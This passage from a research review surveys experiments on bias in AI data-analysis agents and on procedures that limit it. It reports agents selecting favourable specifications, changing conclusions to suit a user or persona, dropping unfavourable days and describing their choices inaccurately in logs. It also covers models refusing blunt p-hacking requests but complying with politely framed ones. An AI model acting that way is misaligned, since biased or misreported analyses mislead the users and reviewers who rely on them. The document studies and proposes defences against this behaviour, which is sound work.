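| Aim and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 points | 0.15 |

With both clarifications, the gap in odds ratios fell by nearly two thirds, but the gap in conclusions fell by only about two fifths. GLM-5.2 now estimated similar effects for alcohol and the vaccine, but it still usually did not call the vaccine harmful.

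The clearer instructions may simply have made GLM-5.2 a better analyst. It already gave the right answer in every alcohol run, so any general improvement could show up only in the vaccine runs, which would narrow the gap. Repeating the experiment on the data with no effect would help test this, because the agent made mistakes under both labels there. A user also has to know which analysis is right before writing instructions like these.

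Another large experiment found much smaller effects of expectations. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models and three datasets, and told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible. This had a modest effect on how often the agents supported the hypothesis, much smaller than the effect of instructions that asked for confirmation. The expectation came from a sentence in the prompt, which may influence a model less than what it learned in training. Bertran and colleagues also told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and GLM-5.2's results suggest that this reduces the effect.

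Newer models may behave differently from the ones Yang tested. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated an experiment in which agents were given political views, and found an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not in Sonnet 5.5.

### How agents decide they have seen enough

Yang's agents had a fixed amount of data and decided only when to stop analysing it. In other experiments, agents decide when to stop gathering evidence, and they often decide badly for reasons unrelated to whether the evidence is welcome.

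In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could secretly break so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. After each search, they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The agents recognised the broken tool's results as useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered no more than 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer.

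An agent that stops late might still be responding to the evidence, so Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made after the same number of searches:

Δ = P(answers, if every result so far was useless) − P(answers, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Δ should be positive for an agent that gives up on a source as useless results accumulate, and zero for one that stops after a set number of steps. For the four open-weight models it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value can mean that an agent answers once it has found something useful, but in a further analysis of the three smaller models, additional useless results didn't make them more likely to stop. These models tended to answer on their last allowed action, which was the eighth when the prompt set a limit of eight and the sixteenth when the researchers doubled it. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better, stopping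 partly in response to the evidence without any prompting.

Other agents stop too early. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on visual puzzles in which a program can work out exactly which answers remain possible. In one, an object is under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted two cups without finding it should lift another, but the models often guessed. Before each move, the models had to list the answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and a model's own list still had several answers, it chose one anyway in 3% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the puzzle. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases.

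Sin and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is how developers train agents. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence.

In both experiments, what the agents said about the evidence had little to do with when they stopped, so their accounts of the evidence are a poor guide to why they stopped. This mismatch isn't a double standard, because an agent that always searches until its limit treats welcome and unwelcome results the same way.

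An agent can also favour its current belief when it chooses what to check. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had 11 models play a game from a 1960 psychology experiment, in which the player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and tries other sets of three to discover it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. If the rule is only "increasing numbers", trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because that set fits too. With ordinary instructions, the models tried between 14 and 72 sets that went against their guess for every 100 that matched it. Models that tried more sets that went against their guess generally found the rule more often.

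Testing an example that fits a guess can disprove the guess if it is too broad, so it isn't always a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used rules broader than the obvious guess, and the strategy works badly for such rules. The models had also just made up their guesses, so the game provides little evidence about beliefs from training.

Gunsilius and colleagues come closest to testing whether an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results it sees. They gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration survey data that Borjas and Breznau had studied and asked it for the most compelling finding. The agent fitted the same statistical model to six measures of support for welfare and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012). In its log, however, it described the additional models as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

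The researchers could check that description because, unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of what it did. They ran fresh copies on 1,000 random subsets of the countries. In 500 of the subsets, the original analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the first time, and the copies chose that analysis in 79 of them. In the other 500, it gave a higher p-value, and the copies chose it in 32. The results evidently affected the choice, regardless of the description in the log.

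In another test, the researchers asked the same agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" from simulated trials of a job programme that had no effect. It reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials (98%), and three other agents did so in 54% to 88% of trials. The data contained 18 outcomes. If these were independent, picking the best one would give a significant result about 60% of the time, so the first agent must also have been choosing among subgroups or models. The bias in these experiments came from a request for something compelling, though, not from the agent's prior beliefs.

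It is also unclear whether agents accept a smaller sample when they like the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that few of these systems check whether their experiments are large enough to test the hypothesis. A researcher could test agents directly by giving one the data from the reading study 60 students at a time, letting it request more for a small penalty, and swapping the paper and screen labels in half of the runs. The researcher would then compare how many students the agent requested before stopping under the original and swapped labels.

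Nobody seems to have published such a test. Its results would need careful interpretation, because even an unbiased agent may collect more data after a surprising result, which leaves it less sure of the answer than an expected one would. The tester would have to measure the agent's prior as a probability, calculate how many extra students that prior justifies, and count only the excess over that number as bias.

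## Data analysis when the user or an assigned role favours a result

Yang's agents had no information about what the user hoped to find. Real requests often reveal a preference. For example, a consultant may need evidence against a merger, or a product manager may want a new feature to look good. In the experiments below, the preference comes from the user's request or from a persona, and the researchers mostly didn't measure the model's own prior.

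### Hospital mergers with a known effect

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated five years of prices in six departments at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged during that time. The mergers raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect on prices in the other three departments. The true average increase across all six was 4.17% by the end of the data.

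An honest analyst could easily get a smaller figure. The increases took up to two years to build up, so an average over the whole period after the merger includes many months with little or no effect. A sound standard analysis that uses this average gives 1.8% or 2.2%, depending on the method.

Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models from four companies, all able to run code, with one of three requests. In the neutral version, the user wanted to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to "show that" they do, or that they do not. Most models answered each request 30 times, but the Gemini models only 15 times because they cost more to run. Allen and Peterson then repeated everything on a relabelled copy of the data, in which the hospitals became shops and the prices became revenue, for a total of 2,160 responses.

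The measure of accuracy uses only the neutral request. For each department, it compares the model's estimates with the true effect:

RMSE = √[(1 ÷ n) × Σ(estimate − true effect)²]

Here n is the number of estimates and Σ means adding up over all of them. A lower average across the six departments means a more accurate model. A second measure, compliance, shows how far the estimate falls when the user wants to show that prices did not rise:

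Compliance = (average estimate, neutral − average estimate, under pressure) ÷ average estimate, neutral

A model whose reported effect falls from 2% to 0.5% has a compliance of 0.75. Compliance is 0 if the user's wish doesn't change the reported effect, and 1 if the effect falls to zero.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often the most compliant. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show no increase, and the best models' estimates generally went up when the user wanted to show one. The pattern was much the same in the shop data.

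The choice of method also changed with the request. An analysis should allow for the gradual build-up of the effect, but few did. Those that did came disproportionately from the strongest models when the user wanted to show an increase, and allowing for the build-up makes the increase look larger because it concentrates on the later months. This resembles the case of the seller of digital textbooks, who applied a sound rule only when it helped.

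### Do better models give way more easily?

Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and is better at working out what the user wants, which gives it more opportunity and more reason to comply. That is plausible, but some of the pattern could be an artefact of how they measured compliance.

Compliance is the change in a model's estimate divided by its neutral estimate, so a model that greatly overestimates the effect looks steadier than it is. If an accurate model lowers its estimate from 2% to zero, it moves by 2 points and its compliance score is 1. An inaccurate model that lowers its estimate from 20% to 15% moves by 5 points, but its score is only 0.25.

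Allen and Peterson also count a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. They would therefore record estimates of 1.8% and zero for a model that calculated 1.8% under both requests but called it an increase under one and statistically unconvincing under the other. The model would still have failed, but in interpreting the result rather than calculating it.

The compliance score also measures only whether a model gives in to pressure to find no effect. A model that gave in to every user who wanted to show an increase, and to nobody else, would get a perfect score for stability. Most of the models date from 2025 and are now several generations old. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, kept to one analytical rule in Yang's medical experiments, but those experiments didn't include a user who wanted a particular result.

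A more basic objection is that "I want to show X" may be an instruction. Someone who asks a research assistant to show that mergers raise prices may be asking for the best case the data allow. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present the findings charitably, add caveats or suggest other analyses, all without changing its conclusions. They compare a model that changes its conclusions to a calculator that answers 5 to "2+2" after the user says they really need it to equal 5.

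This reply is convincing for estimates and claims of significance, since those are supposed to describe the data. It's less convincing for the choice of method, where several options may be defensible and the user has asked for help with one side. A cleaner test would state the user's hope separately from the task, as in "I'm hoping that prices went up. Please determine whether they did." If the estimates still moved, the wording of the task couldn't explain the change.

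### Agents with opposite opinions

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents beliefs about immigration but kept the task neutral. The agents analysed the same survey data on immigration and welfare as the human teams. Some agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the persona of a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare. Others got the persona of a scientist who wants the laws relaxed and thinks immigration doesn't undermine that support. Both personas ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

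Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could look back at all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. The researchers gave each persona to twenty agents. They repeated the procedure for three more questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For the last two, one persona believed in the effect and the other was a sceptic.

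The opposing personas reported different results on all four questions. The immigration estimates measure how support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The human teams that favoured and opposed immigration had differed by 2.8 points, so the gap between the agents was about 72% as large.

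The agents' results looked much more certain than the human teams' results. The two groups of agents differed by 5.7 in their Z statistics (the number of standard errors between an estimate and zero), compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Two of the agents' reports would therefore be more likely to contradict each other while both appearing solid.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which should destroy any real link with welfare attitudes. The opposing agents were still 0.8 points apart, so the personas were evidently enough to produce disagreement from noise. Similar gaps appeared with another agent, Codex running on GPT-5.4, and when the researchers fixed the measures of immigration and welfare in advance. It's a little discouraging that fixing the measures didn't do more, since Yang found that clearer instructions reduced the influence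 of GLM-5.2's own prior.

Miao and colleagues describe their personas as stating only a belief, with no request for a particular result. This is slightly generous, because the pro-immigration persona also included the sentence "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective", and described the scientist as trusting their own judgement about which findings are most credible. An agent could reasonably take this as permission to pick the findings it preferred.

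### How the two sides drifted apart

The logs show bias at two stages. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on average. The gap between them then widened from round to round, as the agents looked at what they had found and decided what to try next. Miao and colleagues call this stage exploration. In the final stage, selection, each group chose final results that suited its persona better than its average result in round ten. Both stages contributed substantially to the bias on all four questions.

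The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration worked. The data included both the immigrant share of a country's population and the rate at which new immigrants arrive. Specifications that used the share tended to give a negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, while those that used the arrival rate more often gave a positive one. The odds of using the arrival rate were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. A researcher could defend either measure, so neither choice looks wrong on its own.

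Every round began by telling the agent to recall its perspective, which may have helped the gap grow. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first round began the same way and the two sides barely differed. The personas seem to have made little difference until the agents had seen some results.

Two agents show what may have happened in between. Both ran a simple regression pooling all the countries and got essentially the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent noted that its models "show consistently negative" effects. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country with itself over time.

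The second agent's objection is a good one, because countries with many immigrants differ from the rest in other ways. But the objection applies equally to the first agent's regression. Supporters of the death penalty in the 1979 experiment were inconsistent in much the same way.

The pro-immigration agent's remedy, comparing countries with themselves, didn't reliably produce the answer its persona preferred. Across thousands of the agents' specifications, it made a negative conclusion somewhat more likely. So an agent can apply a double standard without knowing which analysis will support its belief, just by continuing to look when the current result contradicts that belief. However, the two passages are examples and don't show how often agents reasoned this way.

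The experiment also required each agent to run 100 specifications and then choose one, while 20 of the human teams, sampled at random for another study, had run about 16 each. Having more specifications to choose from gives an agent a much better chance of finding one that suits its persona.

### Reviewers passed most of the reports

Most of the one-sided results came from analyses that passed review. One AI agent first checked each final analysis and repaired errors in its statistical inference. GPT-5.4 then judged a structured summary of the analysis and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). All the gaps described above come from the reports that passed. The pass rates of opposing personas didn't differ significantly on any of the four questions, although with 20 reports on each side of a question, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

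People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, without knowing that an AI had written them or which persona it had. Three people judged each one, and 31 of the 40 (78%) passed by a majority.

These reviews offer limited reassurance. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly (0.30, where 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, but passing every analysis would have matched it on 31. The standard was also fairly low, since an analysis passed if a competent researcher could defend it as one reasonable approach.

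The results therefore show that reports with opposite conclusions looked about equally acceptable to a careful reader, but they don't establish that the analyses were good. The reader saw a summary of one specification and none of the other 99, and the bias was in how the agent chose that one from the 100. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, for locating a reported result among the analyses that someone could have run.

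An auditor that can see the whole process seems to catch more. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output. It rejected between 21% and 23% of runs when the prompt was neutral or merely called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and more than half when the prompt encouraged the agent to look for support. The transcript probably included the prompt, though, so the auditor may partly have been reacting to the instruction. Removing the rejected runs reduced the effect of the instructions but didn't eliminate it.

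### A changed verdict with unchanged estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got quite a different result from the same immigration data. They asked Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 whether immigration reduces support for social policy. In one condition, the prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believes strongly that immigration has this effect and therefore supports tougher immigration laws. In another, it told the agent to try several defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows how many of 20 runs supported the hypothesis.

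| | Neutral prompt | Persona who believes the hypothesis | Instruction to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The persona made little difference to either agent. The small rises in the middle column could easily be due to chance, and each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007, slightly away from the persona's belief.

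This is evidence against the general claim that any stated belief biases an agent's analysis, but differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of an agent's estimates, so their figure can't show whether the agent would pick a convenient one at the end. They also compared agents with a persona to agents without one, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing agents with opposite personas. And their agents didn't have to run 100 specifications or recall their perspective ten times.

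Gunsilius and colleagues found that political views affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues used, but not the newer Sonnet 5.5. If that holds up, some of the disagreement could also come from which model each team tested.

The last column of the table is more worrying. When Claude Code was told to select supporting results, the share of runs in which it supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. The share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, so for the most part it drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers.

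Alizadeh and colleagues read the agents' plans and conclusions. Under the neutral prompt, half of Claude Code's conclusions cited a rule the agent had set beforehand, such as requiring a significant negative effect in at least four of six outcomes. Under the instruction to select, only 2 of 20 did. The agent rarely lowered its standard openly. More often it never wrote one down, so it could decide what counted as support after seeing the results. One run that did loosen the threshold described a result with a p-value of 0.10 as "the largest negative point estimate".

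Claude Code was following the prompt when it selected results, but its verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis should still reflect the results it left out. Codex got the same instruction and mostly didn't change its verdict.

Bertran and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. In it, requests for confirmation had much more effect than calling the hypothesis plausible. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that pushed hardest for confirmation. An instruction may have had more effect when it agreed with the model's prior, which neither team measured.

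### When agents refuse

Agents sometimes recognise p-hacking and refuse to do it. Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, gave the two agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests. When the researchers asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when the researchers made the search for such results sound legitimate, both agents tried many specifications and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the original study's design left more choices open.

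The refusals seem to have depended more on how the request was worded than on what the agent would have to do. This fits Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Code complied with a prompt that asked it to choose among "defensible" approaches. An agent's refusal of a blunt request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a polite one.

It's harder to reconcile with Allen and Peterson, who found that a fairly mild "I want to show" changed the estimates. The direction of the pressure may partly explain the difference, because it is usually easier to find reasons to doubt an effect than to produce a significant result. Asher and colleagues' data had little effect to find, so a compliant agent had to construct one. The hospital data had a real but modest effect, and an agent could please the user by calling it unconvincing.

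Balani and Panda's own experiment gives this idea some support. They gave a model finished summaries of invented results and asked for a report, so it had nothing to calculate. They combined four kinds of request with four kinds of result and collected 30 responses for each combination. When the results showed a real and consistent effect, the model cast unjustified doubt on it in 29 of 30 responses to a request for brutal criticism, and in none of the 30 responses to a neutral request. Its reasons included the sample size, which was 120 observations in both cases.

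Pressure to find an effect didn't make the model invent one. One set of results came from a study with only 24 observations and no significant findings, so the right answer was that the data were inconclusive. When asked to search hard for anything meaningful, the model usually declined to report an effect and flagged the small sample. But all 30 responses wrongly treated the result as good evidence of no effect.

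These requests were much cruder than what a hopeful researcher would probably write. The harsh one told the model to focus only on weaknesses, so a one-sided report was partly what the user had asked for. Another language model judged the responses, and its labels are sometimes puzzling. It marked nearly all of the unjustifiably sceptical reports both as having the wrong conclusion and as having changed only in tone. The figure of 29 out of 30 suggests that models will produce doubt on request, but it does not measure how often they do so unprompted.

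### Dropping the unfavourable days

All the users so far have been fictional. In their November 2026 report on Meta's experimentation agent, Daley and colleagues describe real users, who mostly wanted their new features to succeed. The agent decides which analyses to run, but fixed code calculates every number in its formal reports, so the agent can't nudge an estimate the way a careless analyst might.

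In some sessions, the agent still recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from days unfavourable to the new feature. Some experimenters also asked it to find a run of days with a significant result, or a valid reason to leave out a date that was spoiling one, and it occasionally did. Each number was correct, but it came from selected days.

Leaving out a day can be proper, for instance if the logging system broke down. But an analyst who looks for broken days only among those with results unfavourable to the feature is applying a double standard. Suppose a feature has no effect, and the daily differences between users who have it and users who don't are pure noise. In a two-week experiment with the usual significance threshold, the chance of a significant result in the feature's favour is 2.5%. If the analyst drops the two least favourable days before running the test,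 that chance rises to roughly 12%.

Daley and colleagues don't say how many sessions went wrong, and they had no comparison group. To test whether the agent was responding to what the user wanted, they would need users who hoped the feature would fail, to see whether the agent then suggested dropping the *good* days. It might suggest removing bad days to anybody, perhaps because so many analysts do so in its training data. Their report is still valuable because it shows the behaviour occurring in ordinary work.

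### Hopes that the user doesn't mention

Few researchers state their politics when they make a request. But Bertran and colleagues argue that describing a hypothesis as plausible is roughly equivalent to their milder prompts, and that asking for supporting evidence is closer to their confirmation-seeking prompts. If so, a passing remark about what the user expects should usually have a small effect, while a request for help in making the case may have a large one. Miao and colleagues' results are the main reason to doubt that the effect of a passing remark is usually small.

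Assigning a persona is also an odd way to represent a user's hopes, because it specifies what the agent believes rather than what the user wants. Like the models with political personas that misread tables about gun control, the agent may only be playing a part. Allen and Peterson's wording, "I want to show", is closer to a real user's wish, although it comes with an instruction.

An agent can respond to a user's preference only if it has some sign of it, but even a neutral request may come with clues. The same question about hospital mergers could come from a hospital chain or a competition regulator, and an agent that can read the user's files may well know which. None of these experiments varied such clues while keeping the request neutral. Doing so would be a simple addition to Allen and Peterson's design, and would bring it much closer to the situation of a researcher who never says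 what result they hope for.

Users who don't tell the agent which result they want can still bias what gets reported, by repeating the analysis and keeping only a run they like. Under Alizadeh and colleagues' neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. If the true rate is 10%, a user who starts ten fresh runs has about a 65% chance of getting at least one that supports it. Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 each, so most users could do this.

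Most users would probably influence the agent less deliberately, by asking it to check its work or try another control variable only when the answer was unwelcome. This is a form of optional stopping, and it gradually reveals to the agent which answer the user wants. The controlled experiments here used prompts written in advance, with no user reacting to the results, so they provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when a user repeatedly questions its answers.

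## Procedures that limit the bias without retraining

A user who asks for another check only when the answer is unwelcome could instead choose all the checks before seeing any answer. Several of the procedures below likewise settle a judgement before the result can influence it. The rest repeat the work under changed conditions to find out how much the result influenced the judgement. None of them requires retraining the model, but most of the evidence that they help comes from studies of people or from tasks other than judging a study's methods.

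### Rating the methods before seeing the results

In a results-blind review, the model first gets a study's question, design and analysis plan without the results. It rates the methods and lists its objections, and a program saves both. The model then sees the results and may change its rating, but only if it can point to something in them that bears on the methods, which the mere fact that screens did better does not. If the results show that the psychologist's coin tosses put 150 students in one group and 90 in the other, the model has good reason to suspect the randomisation.

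Whoever prepares the paper also has to remove the title, abstract and discussion if they reveal the outcome, and anything that reveals which result the user hopes for. The model's prior can still influence its judgment somewhat, because the plan names the hypothesis and a model might be harsher on a plan to test a claim it rates as unlikely.

The results have to be withheld from the model, because models are bad at ignoring what they have read. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers with this information differed from its answers without it by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling it to ignore race and gender raised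 the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them raised it to 9.24. The instructions partly reduced the average bias towards particular groups, but they made individual decisions less like those made without the information.

A fresh copy of the model that never saw the information doesn't have this problem. When Christian and Mazor showed the models a fresh copy's answer, the models mostly adopted it. But in a second experiment, on 60 disputes between the user and somebody else, GPT-4.1 accepted the fresh copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but a model that simply combined the copy's verdict with its own leaning towards the user would produce the same pattern.

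This suggests that a reviewer's blind rating should be kept, with any later change recorded next to it. It also suggests that the model shouldn't remove the biasing information itself. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it wrote for its blind copy. Both models are old, though, and neither task involved research methods.

In a results-blind review, the model first rates a study's methods without seeing the results. Two versions of a study with opposite results look identical at this stage, so the first rating can't favour either. Researchers would still need to test whether models lower their ratings more often after seeing an unwelcome result.

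### What registered reports have achieved

Some journals offer registered reports, which are reviewed in two stages. Before the data exist, reviewers judge the question and the planned methods. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Authors can make only minor changes to an approved plan, and only with the editor's agreement.

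Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), the source of the psychology comparison that Lee cited, found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. In sport and exercise science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found support for 79% of all hypotheses in ordinary articles and 54% in registered reports. For first hypotheses alone, the figures were 86% and 70%, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only ten registered reports.

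Less selective publication and less p-hacking probably explain part of these gaps. Researchers may also choose the format when testing riskier ideas, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format had no effect on bias.

Registered reports may also be better studies. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 similar papers, rating the methods before they read the results. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, with large differences in the rigour of the methods and small ones in novelty. However, the Center promotes registered reports, and studies were not assigned to the format at random. Careful researchers may simply be more likely to use it.

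Only part of this would carry over to a model reviewing finished papers. Hiding the results would keep them from biasing the rating, but it couldn't change what the researchers had already done or chosen to submit. A model that reviewed plans could suggest improvements while there was still time to make them, but only if it noticed the flaws, and the reviewers in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* would often have missed them.

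### Committing to an analysis and a stopping point

An agent can commit to a specification before it sees any estimate of the effect. One way is to give it a copy of the data in which a program has shuffled the paper and screen labels among the students. The agent can still find missing values and strange codes, but any difference between the groups is due to chance. Once the agent has written its analysis, the program saves the code and runs it on the real data. The agent can run further analyses afterwards, as long as it labels them exploratory.

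Specifying the analysis in advance stops the agent from choosing a specification because of its result. The agent's prior can still influence the choice, so an agent that expects a vaccine to be harmless might commit to a misleading adjustment. More detailed instructions narrowed GLM-5.2's gap between alcohol and the vaccine but did not close it. Gunsilius and colleagues also point out that specifying everything in advance gives up the flexibility that makes coding agents useful.

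The commitment should cover when to stop. Testing the data five times at the usual threshold gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. If the psychologist commits to five equally spaced tests with a threshold of about 0.016 for each, the overall chance falls to 5%. For repeated analyses, the simplest rule is to run the same checks whatever the first result and report them all. This prevents the bias toward paper that arose when the agent rechecked only the results that favored screens.

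People often don't keep such commitments. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports on an analysis of preregistered brain-wave studies, which found that only 15 of the 92 that had led to published papers followed their plans completely. The lead researcher suspects that busy scientists don't bother to report small changes, not that they are cheating. An agent's commitment is easier to enforce because a program can run the saved code without letting the agent edit it again.

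Committing to a procedure in advance is harder when a language model is the measuring instrument. For example, researchers using one to sort thousands of interviews into categories might try different prompts and models until they find a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that they finalise the procedure on current models, then run the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tried when they made the commitment. This reduced p-hacking in the experiments, but four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that allowed it.

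Researchers who test agents can p-hack too, for instance by trying several phrasings of a swap test and reporting the one with the largest gap. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a standard template for registering such experiments and wants conferences, journals and funders to make registration routine.

### Reviewing the reversed study as well

A user can also run a swap test during an ordinary review by giving the real study to one session and a copy with the opposite result to another. In his 1984 follow-up, Lord asked people to consider how they would have judged the opposite finding, and the swap test makes that comparison directly. The swap test should work better than asking a model to imagine the opposite result, because GPT-4.1 was bad at estimating its own blind decisions.

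One pair of reviews can't show that the model is biased, because its objections also vary between runs of the same prompt. But the user can still pool the objections from both reviews and check each against the real study. If bias makes the model search one version more thoroughly for flaws, the real study benefits from that search whichever version it was.

The main difficulty is making a believable reversed copy. This is easy for a short abstract but hard for a long paper whose discussion explains why the result occurred, and it may not work for a famous study. When the model analyzes data, the user can swap the group labels or call the exposure "X". An agent can still make mistakes with neutral labels, however. GPT-5.6 Sol often reported harm from Yang's unnamed exposure when there was none.

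### Asking several models

If three models each make a mistake 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

Models often share priors, probably because they learn from much the same text. All four of Yang's agents ranked alcohol as a likelier cause of throat cancer than the vaccine, so a vote among them would tend to keep that bias. Disagreement between models is therefore more useful than agreement, because it identifies a judgement that a person should check. Using several models helps more against habits they don't share, such as picking whichever result looks strongest.

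### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

A reader of a finished paper usually can't see which other analyses the researchers could have run. Miao and colleagues estimate the results of those analyses and measure how unusual the reported result is among them. They call this measure the m-value, short for "multiverse value".

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set of acceptable analyses of the same data. Doubling the smaller probability allows for unusual results in either direction, as in a two-sided test.

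Suppose the reference set for the reading study contains 200 analyses, and an article reports that the group that read on paper did better by 2.4 standard errors. The p-value is about 0.016, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference with that analysis. But only 4 of the 200 analyses favour paper by at least as much, so the m-value is 2 × 4/200, or 0.04, which means the result depends heavily on the choice of analysis. If 70 of the 200 had favoured paper by at least as much, the m-value would be 0.70 and the result would be typical.

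The Agentic Bootstrap is their method for building the reference set. For the immigration question, it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote personas for and against immigration, plus a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents with each persona ran about 100 specifications each and logged every one, not only their final choice.
3. Other agents repaired and reviewed the analyses, which left 4,392 of about 6,000.
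4. The researchers compared each result reported by the human teams with this set.

The whole reference set cost about $100, and anyone can reuse it to check other claims about the same data and question.

Of the 897 human analyses, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05 and 1.8% had m-values below 0.01. If the analyses had been typical of the set, these figures would have been about 5% and 1%. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

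Miao and colleagues say this is consistent with substantial selective reporting. But people and agents may also have different habits. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and some of these could look extreme for that reason alone. The 42 teams also averaged about 21 analyses each, so most of these results weren't a single finding that a team had picked out.

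A different reference set can give a different m-value. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a strongly negative result look ordinary, even though neither the data nor the result had changed. But the original set, built with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one rebuilt with GPT-5.4 agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This is some evidence that the method is stable, though the two models could also agree because they share the same tendencies.

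A result can have a high m-value and still be wrong, or have been selected. If most agents make the same mistake and the reviewers miss it, the correct analysis will look unusual. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for the immigration result that GPT-6-Luna had picked out of six.

### Selective replay

Gunsilius and colleagues developed another method, selective replay, which estimates how much more often an agent reports an analysis when the data make it look good.

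1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one finding, with its p-value and code.
2. A program draws random subsets of the data, runs the agent's code on each and checks whether the p-value is at least as low as the original one.
3. Fresh copies of the agent get the original prompt and one subset each, and start the analysis from scratch.
4. The researchers count how often the copies choose the original analysis when it looks at least that good, and how often when it looks worse.

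They then correct the p-value:

corrected p = (p × a₁) ÷ [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

Here a₁ is the share of copies that choose the same analysis when it looks at least as good as it first did, and a₀ is the share that choose it when it looks worse.

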